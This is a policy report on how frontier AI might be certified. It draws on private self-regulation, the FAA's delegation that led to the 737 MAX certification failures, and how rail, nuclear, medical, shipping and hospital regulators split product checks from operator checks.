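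The case for delegating to a private body is mainly about skill and speed. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant, and he expects people from the industry to write rules faster and more expertly than officials. He accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but says it has never done so. He also expects rivalry between developers to help with enforcement, because each rule burdens some more than others and some company will usually want it applied strictly. He contrasts delegation with the improvisation of mid-2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

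Thomas also argues that a private body would be more independent, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss a private body's board. But the case law requires a public supervisor who can overrule the board, and the president controls that supervisor, so the board can only be partly independent.

### Cato's objection

The Cato Institute argues that the public control needed to make self-regulation constitutional would defeat its purpose. A private body that could keep a model off the market would hold power over billions of dollars, so courts would insist on close public control. That would mean more of the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

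Cato finds this pattern in the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975 Congress responded to gaps in the exchanges' performance by expanding the SEC's powers over their rules and discipline, and the private regulators gradually became much more like parts of the federal government. Cato concedes that some of this was justified.

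The delay public control would cause depends on the number of decisions. The horseracing Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings in June 2026, and having the FTC approve each one in advance would be a heavy burden. Frontier AI should produce far fewer decisions. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market pass his threshold, so a small expert staff could probably review every refusal to release one. Approving every request for documents, as the Fifth Circuit's reasoning seems to require, would take more of the staff's time.

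### Designing around the objection

The release decision is the weakest part of Thomas's design because it could come uncomfortably close to the expulsion in Alpine. He leaves substantial fines and the suspension of models already in use to the supervisor, but he requires a model to pass safety evaluations before deployment. If the private body's staff found that Larch failed, Calder would have to appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a court. Unless the statute suspended the finding during the appeal, Larch would stay off the market and a competitor might take its customers.

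The private body should therefore send its results and a recommendation to the supervisor, which should issue any refusal itself. Cato similarly recommends letting private bodies set standards, test and audit, while an agency decides whether to compel disclosure, punish a company or block a model, or at least promptly reviews the private body's decision before it takes effect. It also wants Congress to set deadlines for the agency and decide in advance whether a company may release a model under interim safeguards during an appeal.

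A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. If the supervisor lets its 14 days pass and the private refusal then becomes final, a private body has blocked Larch without any official agreeing. If Larch may go on sale instead, an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by accident. It is safer for the statute itself to forbid the release of any covered model until the supervisor decides, because Congress would then be keeping Larch off the market. Calder would need the right to ask a court to order an overdue decision.

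Rule-writing is easier to fix. Thomas already requires the supervisor to approve every rule, and he would let the supervisor impose its own rule if the private body stalled. He also wants to confine the supervisor's edits to the private body's subject matter, to stop a political appointee from taking over. Such a limit is probably lawful. The FTC may rewrite horseracing rules only to serve the statute's purposes, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that this gave the FTC enough control.

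An independent majority on the board reduces the danger in Carter Coal, that companies will regulate their competitors. The horseracing Authority has five governors from outside the industry and four from inside, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that self-interested people were running it. If the government had permanent power to appoint most of the board, courts might treat the body as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railway Amtrak. Its leaders could then count as federal officers, whom the president normally appoints with the Senate's consent. Thomas gives the supervisor only a veto over candidates, which probably keeps the board private.

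Cato would also divide the work by subject. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. This could improve supervision, although Cato admits that companies might look for the most lenient body. The division does little to solve the constitutional problem, since a cyber body that could ban Larch on its own authority would be just as vulnerable in court as a general one. Cato instead answers its own constitutional objection by leaving coercive decisions to the government.

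The table applies these limits to a binding federal audit, on the cautious assumption that the Fifth Circuit's view of enforcement survives. An EU institution would also have to make the broad policy choices itself.

| Step | Can a private body do it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | It can draft and propose them | An agency adopts them and can rewrite them because it disagrees with the policy |
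| Collecting the evidence | Yes | An agency approves any subpoena, search or other compulsory demand |
| Judging the evidence | Yes, as a recommendation | An agency can examine the evidence afresh and reach a different conclusion |
| Taking the binding decision | No | An official decides before any refusal or penalty takes effect |
| Overseeing the auditors | It can inspect them and report on their competence | An agency supervises the inspectors and decides whether to remove an auditor |

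## How the FAA delegates the approval of aircraft designs

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer's own engineers can decide on the government's behalf that parts of a new aircraft meet the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, has delegated such decisions to private individuals for decades. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators then documented in unusual detail what happened when the FAA delegated much of a safety approval to the company it was regulating.

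The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate, and the airline that flies it needs a separate approval.

### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer first applies to the FAA, which normally holds a new design to the rules in force on the date of the application. Boeing applied for approval of the first 737 MAX on 30 June 2012 and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). That report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA convened after the MAX crashes. The panel's members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA, but none of the FAA members had worked on the MAX's certification.

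The FAA then settles the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. It can add special conditions for a novel feature that the rules do not cover, grant exemptions, or accept a different feature that gives an equivalent level of safety. The MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, so it came under the Changed Product Rule, which requires the manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and any parts that those changes affect. The MAX's certification basis mixed rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. The panel describes compliance, and the certification process as a whole, as the result of a negotiation between the manufacturer and the FAA.

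The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out the tests and analyses it will use to show that an area of the design, such as the flight controls, meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate.

The manufacturer carries out tests and analyses to "show compliance" with each requirement. The FAA makes a "finding of compliance" when it judges that the evidence for that requirement is good enough. Once the findings are complete, the FAA issues the type certificate if it also finds that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

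| Step | Manufacturer's part | FAA's part | Can a delegate do the FAA's part for a new airliner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Describes the design and applies | Opens a project and assigns staff | No |
| Certification basis | Proposes which rules apply | Decides which rules apply | No |
| Certification plans | Proposes how to show compliance | Accepts the plans and decides which to retain | Yes, for delegated plans |
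| Tests and analyses | Carries them out and reports the results | Witnesses some tests and flies others | Yes |
| Findings of compliance | Submits the evidence | Judges it against each requirement | Yes |
| Type certificate | Holds it and answers for the design | Issues it | No |

The FAA therefore keeps control over the criteria and the binding decision, and delegates much of the work of collecting and judging the evidence. This division is close to the one that the court cases on private regulators allow.

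### Employees who act for the government

Federal law lets the FAA delegate to a qualified private person any matter related to issuing a certificate, including the examination, testing and inspection behind it. The FAA can withdraw a delegation whenever it thinks fit. It can also reconsider and reverse a delegate's decision, on its own initiative or at the request of someone affected. Judges in the horseracing cases looked for this kind of power to overrule private decisions, and the FAA has it on paper.

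In the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints individuals. A designated engineering representative, for example, is an engineer appointed to approve technical data in a particular specialty. Some of these engineers work for manufacturers and others are independent consultants.

Under a rule it adopted in 2005, the FAA can instead delegate to a whole organisation through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit and chooses employees to serve in it. These employees make findings for the FAA, while the company pays them and manages their careers. The FAA approves the unit's procedures and supervises the unit as a whole. A dedicated FAA office, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, did this for Boeing.

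The main argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new wing or flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most of the world's aviation authorities use delegation to draw on such people. Another argument is the amount of work involved. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do it all itself. Delegation should also be faster, since a manufacturer doesn't have to wait for an FAA engineer to become free, and it lets the FAA's specialists spend their time on the riskiest parts of the design.

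Delegation depends on the FAA knowing which parts are riskiest. It also depends on unit members rejecting their employer's work when they should, even if that delays a product on which the company has staked billions of dollars.

### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX to make the aircraft handle as the rules required. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. It responded to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, using only one of the two sensors that measured it.

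The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this led to both crashes. On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor made MCAS force the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off. The aircraft had had the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, after MCAS had activated four times.

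Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended the system to low speeds, where the MAX behaved unacceptably when close to a stall. Christopher Hart, chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, describes this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing had already written its plans and early safety assessments by then, and much of what went wrong in the certification resulted from this change.

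### What the FAA was not told

Boeing did not tell the FAA about "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), which covers a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The inspector general found in a later audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

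The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted under them, to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Many of the documents were revisions of ones written for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Someone at the FAA who read them all would still not have learned how the system was built, what signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The panel says some FAA staff may have received briefings on MCAS, but it could not see what Boeing told them.

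The FAA board that decides how much training pilots need also did not fully know about MCAS, because the system's description was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. The board therefore could not properly judge what pilots should learn about it.

Investigators disagree about how deliberate this was. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, says Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, pilots and its own customers. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Hart asks whether a cumbersome and bureaucratic ODA process had stifled communication. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the FAA could not assess a system it did not know about.

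The FAA would not have solved this problem just by taking back the delegated work. An FAA engineer with the same incomplete documents would have started with the same misunderstanding, though perhaps with more reason than a Boeing employee to ask awkward questions.

### Where the FAA lacked expertise

A specialist could have challenged some of the mistaken assumptions, such as those behind the test of how the aircraft handles when its stabilizer is in the wrong position. The rule assumes that the pilot reacts after three seconds. Boeing used the speed at which the ordinary electric control moves the stabilizer, 0.2 degrees per second, so the test covered an error of 0.6 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, which gives 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 35% more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also doubts the three-second assumption, which dates from a time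 when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Pilots on an ordinary flight are not expecting a failure, and on both accident flights they were dealing with several alarms at once.

The safety assessment contains another example. It classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", and the probability of such a failure has to be no more than one in ten million. The assessment reached this limit by multiplying the probability *p* that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions:

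10⁻³ × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴

The system itself could then fail a thousand times more often than the limit suggests. The panel says this approach is not standard and that the one-in-a-thousand figure is meant for choosing which test flights to make.

The FAA was poorly equipped to catch such problems. According to the panel, it had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and nobody designed a human-factors test for MCAS. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had to judge the plans it had kept for its own review and also supervise Boeing's unit. It was short of staff, and in some cases its engineers had limited experience of important technical aspects of the MAX. This weakens the argument that an agency should delegate because it lacks specialists, since it then also lacks the people to check the delegates' work.

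### What delegation itself contributed

The FAA delegated more of the certification plans as the Boeing 737 Max project went on. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

That percentage alone does not show whether the delegation is safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged, but it also found that the FAA was not adequately engaged with MCAS. An agency could safely delegate 95% of the work if it kept everything dangerous in the remaining 5%, but it could also lose sight of a critical system after delegating only 20%.

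The choice of what to retain was therefore the weakest point in the arrangement. The panel could not determine how items were selected for the FAA's specialists to review. Other countries' authorities publish guidelines for this choice, typically to retain items that are critical or novel or that have caused trouble before. The panel thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a military tanker. But the FAA relied on an out-of-date description from Boeing to decide how much attention MCAS needed. The failure to keep the FAA informed probably made the delegation look safer than it was, and the delegation then made FAA engineers less likely to notice the missing information.

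Pressure on Boeing's unit members made their judgement less reliable. The panel heard of signs of undue pressure on those working on the MAX and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation". The inspector general's audit concluded that the unit's process and structure did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. A later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers describes "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff in the MAX programme and managers who did not listen to engineers with specific expertise during certification.

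These accounts establish that the pressure was real, but not that it made any unit member approve MCAS against their judgement. The evidence that the FAA lacked information about MCAS is much more direct.

The rules were also at fault. The sensor that triggered both crashes was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the MAX's changes affected it. The Changed Product Rule focused attention on changed parts and the parts those changes affected, but did not cover an old part that could affect a new one. The panel and the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. A completely independent examiner who applied the same rules could have approved the same aircraft.

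### Repairs since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new or modified airliner, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. It also requires the FAA to approve each new unit member and forbids a manufacturer's managers from interfering with unit members' work. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features. The act also authorised money for more specialists.

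It also required an outside review, which the FAA expert panel reported in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The FAA later told Boeing to address the panel's findings in a plan to improve its safety culture.

Other reforms have been slow. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021. The FAA agreed with all of them and expected to finish 13 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but two were still open in 2026. One of these is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals with new technology in old designs, such as the MAX's sensor.

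In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of problems with production quality. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). The FAA returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026, explaining that for eight months inspectors had seen comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing's wider ODA has continued throughout, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years.

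Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate, and more regulators could try it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial is weaker evidence of how Boeing's staff will behave without that comparison. The trial also tested whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so a correctly built MAX in 2018 would still have contained it. The return of this power therefore doesn't show that Boeing's unit members would now stop a bad design.

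Direct government approval has its own limits. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. The aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its airworthiness certificate. A check at the end of the production line is a poor way to find missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, the agency then barred Boeing from expanding MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. The FAA now gives a similar reason for delegating the certificates again, saying its inspectors can do more good by watching critical stages of assembly.

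### Who pays when a spot check misses something

If the FAA approves an unsafe aircraft, the victims can sue the manufacturer but usually cannot sue the government. The Supreme Court set this limit on suits against the government in United States v. Varig Airlines (1984). In 1973, a fire started in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flown by the Brazilian airline Varig from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and more than 120 people died. The airline and victims' families claimed that the government had negligently certified an aircraft whose lavatory waste bin did not meet the fire rules.

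The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for its employees' negligence, with an exception for decisions that involve discretion over policy. The Court held unanimously that the exception covered the government's decision to check manufacturers' work by sampling it, because deciding how to spread a limited number of inspectors over a large industry is a policy choice. The exception also protected the employees who carried out the spot checks. The manufacturer had the duty to make the aircraft comply, and the FAA's role was to police compliance.

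The protection does not apply when officials ignore a specific mandatory instruction, because they have no discretion to do so. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The Court therefore let the case go ahead.

Varig makes delegation cheaper for the government, which will rarely have to pay damages for choosing to check too little. The rule makes sense because an agency that risked a lawsuit over every part it did not inspect might stop approving aircraft. But it means pressure on the FAA to supervise its delegates well comes mostly from Congress, the inspector general and the press, and in the MAX's case that pressure was strongest after people had died.

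A federal authority that approved Calder's model Larch would probably have the same protection. The authority can test only a tiny sample of what users might ask, and choosing the sample is a matter of judgement. A hospital that suffered an attack would have a stronger case against the authority if Congress had ordered a specific test and officials had skipped it. Mandatory tests would give the authority a stronger reason to be careful, though they might be out of date within a year.

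### What carries over to AI

The expertise argument for delegation is at least as strong for AI as for aircraft, so a government might well be tempted to let a unit of Calder's employees make findings about Larch on its behalf. The 737 MAX case suggests that the government should choose those employees itself and speak to them without going through their managers.

Developers would also need to tell the authority about changes to a model during the approval process. Suppose Calder submits Larch as a model that answers questions, then decides halfway through the approval to let it operate a computer unattended for days. Tests of the first version would provide little information about the second, just as the early assessments of MCAS provided little information about the system that Boeing eventually sold. Requiring developers to report such changes, and automatically transferring anything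 novel to government staff, would address the failure for which the evidence is clearest.

The changed-product problem also arises when AI developers update a model. A developer may want to retest only what is new, but an old ability that was harmless in a chatbot, such as writing code, can become dangerous once the update lets the model run the code itself. The authority should ask which old features could affect the new one, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended for aircraft.

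Aviation's standards are much harder to copy. FAA engineers work from detailed design rules that regulators have revised over decades, often in response to accidents. Hart put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. With that record, engineers know roughly how often many kinds of parts fail and can combine those rates to estimate the risk of a whole system.

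Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, and testing alone is a poor substitute. If testers send Larch 500 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, they can be 95% confident that it would help with fewer than about 3/500, or 0.6%, of similar requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the limit for a hazardous failure on an aircraft, they would need about 30 million refusals in a row. The result would still apply only to requests like the ones they sent, and an attacker would look for different ones.

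When standards are weaker, a delegate has to use more judgement, and a conflict of interest can more easily affect the result. An engineer has little scope to favour her employer when checking whether a bracket can bear a specified load, but a great deal when deciding whether Larch's safeguards are "adequate". The case for letting a company's own staff make the finding is therefore weaker for AI than for most aircraft parts.

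An AI auditor would also have less time. Boeing's application took nearly five years, and an AI company may release several models in that time. The FAA can also correct a mistake by grounding the aircraft, as it did with 171 planes the day after the door panel blew out. A government could order Calder to switch Larch off on Calder's own servers, but if Calder had already published the model's weights, other people could keep running their copies.

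## How safety regulators certify products and services separately

A well-designed aircraft is still dangerous if the airline trains its pilots badly, so the FAA approves aircraft designs and airlines separately. Most safety regulators make a similar distinction. In product certification, the regulator approves a design or a manufactured item. In operator certification, it approves an organisation to provide a service, based on the organisation's people, equipment and procedures.

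In several industries, private bodies supply much of the evidence about products while public officials judge the operators. Shipping, hospitals and medical laboratories are exceptions. Medical testing is probably the closest precedent for AI, so AI may not fit the pattern either.

### Aircraft and airlines

A type certificate covers a design, so one certificate can apply to thousands of aircraft. Under the federal rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 21.51*, it lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. Provisional type certificates last 24 or 12 months, depending on their class, according to *§ 21.77 Duration* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The airworthiness certificate for an individual aircraft normally lasts as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its maintenance follows the rules, according to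 the eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*.

An airline needs an air carrier certificate, and the rules in eCFR's *Part 119* are mostly about the company. It must apply at least 90 days before it wants to start flying, and run proving tests under the rules that would apply if it were already certified. The FAA investigates, and can issue the certificate if it finds that the company has adequate equipment and can operate safely. It can refuse if the company has given a key job to someone who helped cause another operator to lose its certificate, which would be irrelevant to an engineer checking the strength of a wing.

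The certificate comes with operations specifications, a document setting out what the airline may do. For scheduled flights by large airlines, it lists each aircraft by type and serial number, the airports the airline may use and the limits on its routes. It also sets time limits for overhauling engines and other parts. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport, even if the aircraft itself is safe.

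The FAA can change these specifications without taking away the whole certificate. It normally gives the airline at least seven days to respond and at least 30 days before the change takes effect, and the airline can suspend the change by asking for reconsideration. In an emergency, the change takes effect on the day the airline receives notice.

Like a type certificate, an air carrier certificate has no fixed term. It lasts until the airline surrenders it or the FAA ends it, under eCFR's *§ 119.61 Duration and surrender of certificate and operations specifications*. The airline must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling its own risks. FAA inspectors continue to monitor the airline after it starts flying.

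### Trains and train companies

European rail fits the supposed rule better than aviation does. Under the EU's 2016 directive on railway interoperability, the applicant for approval of a new train, usually its manufacturer, chooses a notified body to check it. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has assessed and put forward for such checks. It checks subsystems such as the rolling stock and the on-board signalling against detailed EU specifications and issues a certificate for each one that passes. The applicant then declares, on its own responsibility, that the subsystem meets the rules.

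A public authority still has to authorise the vehicle. The EU Agency for Railways does this if the vehicle will run in more than one member state. If it will run in only one, the applicant can choose the national safety authority instead. The authority checks that the file is complete, relevant and consistent, which is much less work than repeating the notified body's tests. The authorisation has no general expiry date, but the owner needs a new authorisation if an upgrade could make the vehicle less safe overall.

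A company that runs trains needs a safety certificate under a separate directive, also from 2016. The EU agency or a national authority assesses the company's safety management system and issues the certificate, which the company must renew at least every five years. National authorities then supervise the company to check whether it does what its documents describe.

Even in rail, the industry that best illustrates the division between private checks of products and public checks of operators, the division is only approximate because private bodies also judge some organisations. A company responsible for maintaining freight wagons can get its certificate from an accredited private certifier. Notified bodies also approve the manufacturer's quality system under some of the procedures for checking trains.

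### Reactor parts and nuclear plants

Stein and colleagues' nuclear case concerned cybersecurity, where a public body takes part in every step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats steel parts differently. It requires reactor vessels and other important pressure-bearing parts to meet a code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body. The code requires the manufacturer to hire an ASME-accredited inspection agency, which is often part of an insurance company. The agency's inspector reviews the manufacturer's records, watches important tests and signs a report on the finished part. The report does not expire, but the plant's owner must keep inspecting the part once it is in use.

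A company needs an NRC licence to run a reactor; the inspector's signature is not enough. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by up to 20 years at a time. NRC staff review the reactor's design themselves and judge whether the applicant has the skill and money to run it.

One licence therefore covers both the plant and the company that runs it, but the NRC still assesses them separately. If the owner sells the plant, the NRC must approve the new licence holder even though the reactor is the same. Control-room operators need individual licences, which last six years. Resident inspectors from the NRC work at the plant and watch how the company runs it.

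An operator's conduct can make a sound component dangerous. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The vessel had met the code when it was new, but its owner had let acid deposits build up for years. Government inspectors stationed at the plant had not caught the problem either, so even permanent public inspection can miss serious damage.

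### Test kits and laboratories

US medical testing reverses the supposed rule. The manufacturer of a product, such as a pregnancy test kit sold in shops, submits evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff usually judge it themselves. For some lower-risk devices, the manufacturer can pay an accredited private firm to do the first review, but the FDA still makes the decision. Its permission generally doesn't expire.

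The service is the testing of patients' samples by laboratories. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency for public health insurance, regulates these laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). CMS's *CLIA Certification* explains that a laboratory that does moderately or highly complex tests can choose inspection by the government, through CMS or a state agency, or by one of seven private non-profit accreditors. Either way, it is inspected every two years, and CMS issues its certificate, which lasts two years.

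CMS must approve each accreditor, and government inspectors revisit a limited percentage of the laboratories that the accreditors have checked. These visits test the accreditor's work as well as the laboratory's.

The product check also affects the service check. The FDA decides which tests are so simple that a wrong result is unlikely, and laboratories that do only these tests have no routine inspections. Laboratories that do harder tests need a different certificate. A new laboratory can start complex testing on a registration certificate before its first inspection, which avoids delay but means its first patients rely on a laboratory that hasn't been inspected.

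### A product that nobody sells

Some laboratories design their own tests and use them only in-house. The FDA has long claimed authority to regulate these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. Until 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, it mostly chose not to use that authority and concentrated on kits that manufacturers sold widely to laboratories and the public.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this policy. It added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. Trade and professional associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, the court held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, while the law on devices covers physical articles. It also pointed to CLIA, in which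 Congress had set up a separate system for laboratories. The instruments and chemicals that a laboratory buys are still devices, but the FDA can't treat the testing service as one.

The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), and it removed the ten words that September. AABB, an association for blood banks and related fields, had opposed the rule because it could burden laboratories financially, hold back innovation and harm patient care. AABB is one of the seven private accreditors, so it has an interest in laboratories staying under CLIA.

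The ruling leaves a gap because CLIA inspectors check whether a laboratory measures something accurately, but not whether the measurement identifies a disease, which an FDA review would normally cover. New York's health department reviews many laboratory-developed tests, but no federal body routinely does so before patients get their results.

The gap could be expensive. The main estimate in FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) is that ending the rule will save about $1.4 billion a year but give up about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, averaged over 20 years at a 7% discount rate. The estimated savings range from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion a year, and the lost benefits from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion. These ranges overlap, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth. The FDA also left out any effect on innovation, which was one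 of the main complaints of the rule's opponents.

Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, had already shown the risk of relying on the laboratory check alone. It used machines it had designed itself in a CLIA-certified laboratory, and the FDA had cleared only one of its tests. CMS inspectors found serious deficiencies at the laboratory in late 2015, after patients had used its results to make decisions, and CMS revoked its certificate in 2016. Inspecting the service eventually worked, but reviewing the product before its first use would have protected more people.

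### Ships, hospitals and a nuclear club

In shipping, private bodies check both the product and its operator. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, set technical rules for ships and survey ships to check that they meet them. Many governments also authorise these societies to do the surveys that international law requires of ships flying their flag. Since the late 1990s, the International Safety Management Code has required the company operating a ship to have a safety management system, which a government can also authorise a classification society to audit. The company then receives one certificate and each ship receives another. Both are valid for up to five years, with further checks in between.

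A body that both inspects a ship and audits its operator can connect problems on board with problems in the company's office, but if it is lenient or careless, it can miss both. In 2015, the US cargo ship El Faro sank in a hurricane and all 33 people aboard died. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, had surveyed the ship and audited its operator's safety management on behalf of the US Coast Guard. Federal investigators mainly blamed the captain's decisions but also listed the company's inadequate safety management system as a contributing cause. Congress later told the Coast Guard to supervise such societies more closely.

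Hospitals are another exception. To receive payments from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can either be inspected by a state agency or obtain accreditation from a private body approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), such as the Joint Commission. Accreditors must reinspect hospitals at least every three years, and state inspectors recheck a sample of accredited hospitals. CMS decides whether a hospital may take part in Medicare. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it let hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission qualify automatically. A 2008 law ended this, and the commission now needs CMS's approval, as its competitors do.

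The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute sends teams to evaluate how each company runs its plants and keeps the detailed results confidential. It can't license or shut down a plant, so its evaluations only supplement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections.

| What is certified | Who gathers the evidence | Who signs | How long it lasts |
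|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Manufacturer and its delegated engineers; FAA | FAA | No fixed term |
| Airline | Airline, through proving tests; FAA | FAA | No fixed term |
| EU train | Notified body; applicant | EU agency or national authority | No general expiry, but some upgrades need a new authorisation |
| EU train company | Company; public authority | EU agency or national authority | Up to 5 years |
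| Nuclear pressure part | Manufacturer; private inspector | Manufacturer and private inspector | No fixed term |
| Nuclear plant and its operator | Applicant; NRC | NRC | Up to 40 years, with extensions |
| Diagnostic test kit | Manufacturer | FDA | Generally no fixed term |
| Medical laboratory | CMS, a state agency or a private accreditor | CMS | 2 years |
| Ship | Classification society or government | Government or classification society | Up to 5 years |
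| Shipping company | Classification society or government | Government or classification society | Up to 5 years |
| Hospital treating Medicare patients | State agency or private accreditor | CMS | Accreditor returns within 3 years |

### Why private bodies get some jobs

Private bodies check products in some of these industries and operators in others. Government's control over final permission varies much less. A public authority signs the operator's approval in every industry except shipping, where it may authorise a classification society to sign. A public authority also signs the approval for most complete products, though a private signature is enough for a reactor part.

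A fixed design makes private checking easier. The notified body can examine one train, and the results apply to every other train of the same design. If somebody doubts the results, a second laboratory can repeat the test. But an organisation changes whenever it hires a new manager or cuts its maintenance budget, so two inspectors who visit six months apart may disagree only because the organisation has changed.

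A settled standard helps even more because it leaves the private inspector less discretion. ASME's code, for example, specifies the tests a weld must pass. This could explain why the NRC accepts a private inspector's sign-off on a pressure vessel but uses its own staff to decide whether a whole plant is safe.

The most useful kind of check depends on where the hazard comes from. Testing a wing's design before anyone flies it protects every passenger from a wing that is too weak. To prevent pilots from flying tired, the FAA has to check the airline's schedules, and check them again after they change. Many accidents involve both faulty equipment and poor operation. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, cracks in metal parts caused a leak, and the damage became dangerous because the company didn't deal with it.

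These explanations don't fit every case. Airlines have thousands of pages of settled rules, yet the FAA still inspects them directly. Hospital standards involve at least as much judgement, yet private accreditors do much of the inspecting. The number of organisations to inspect is probably part of the reason. The United States has fewer than a hundred working commercial reactors but hundreds of thousands of medical laboratories, including small ones in doctors' offices. This contrast fits Stein and colleagues' emphasis on market concentration.

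Another possible explanation is that officials used private bodies mainly because those bodies already had the inspectors. Lloyd's Register, ASME's boiler code and the Joint Commission all existed before the government schemes that now rely on them. If that is right, the table shows what governments inherited and is not a record of what works best.

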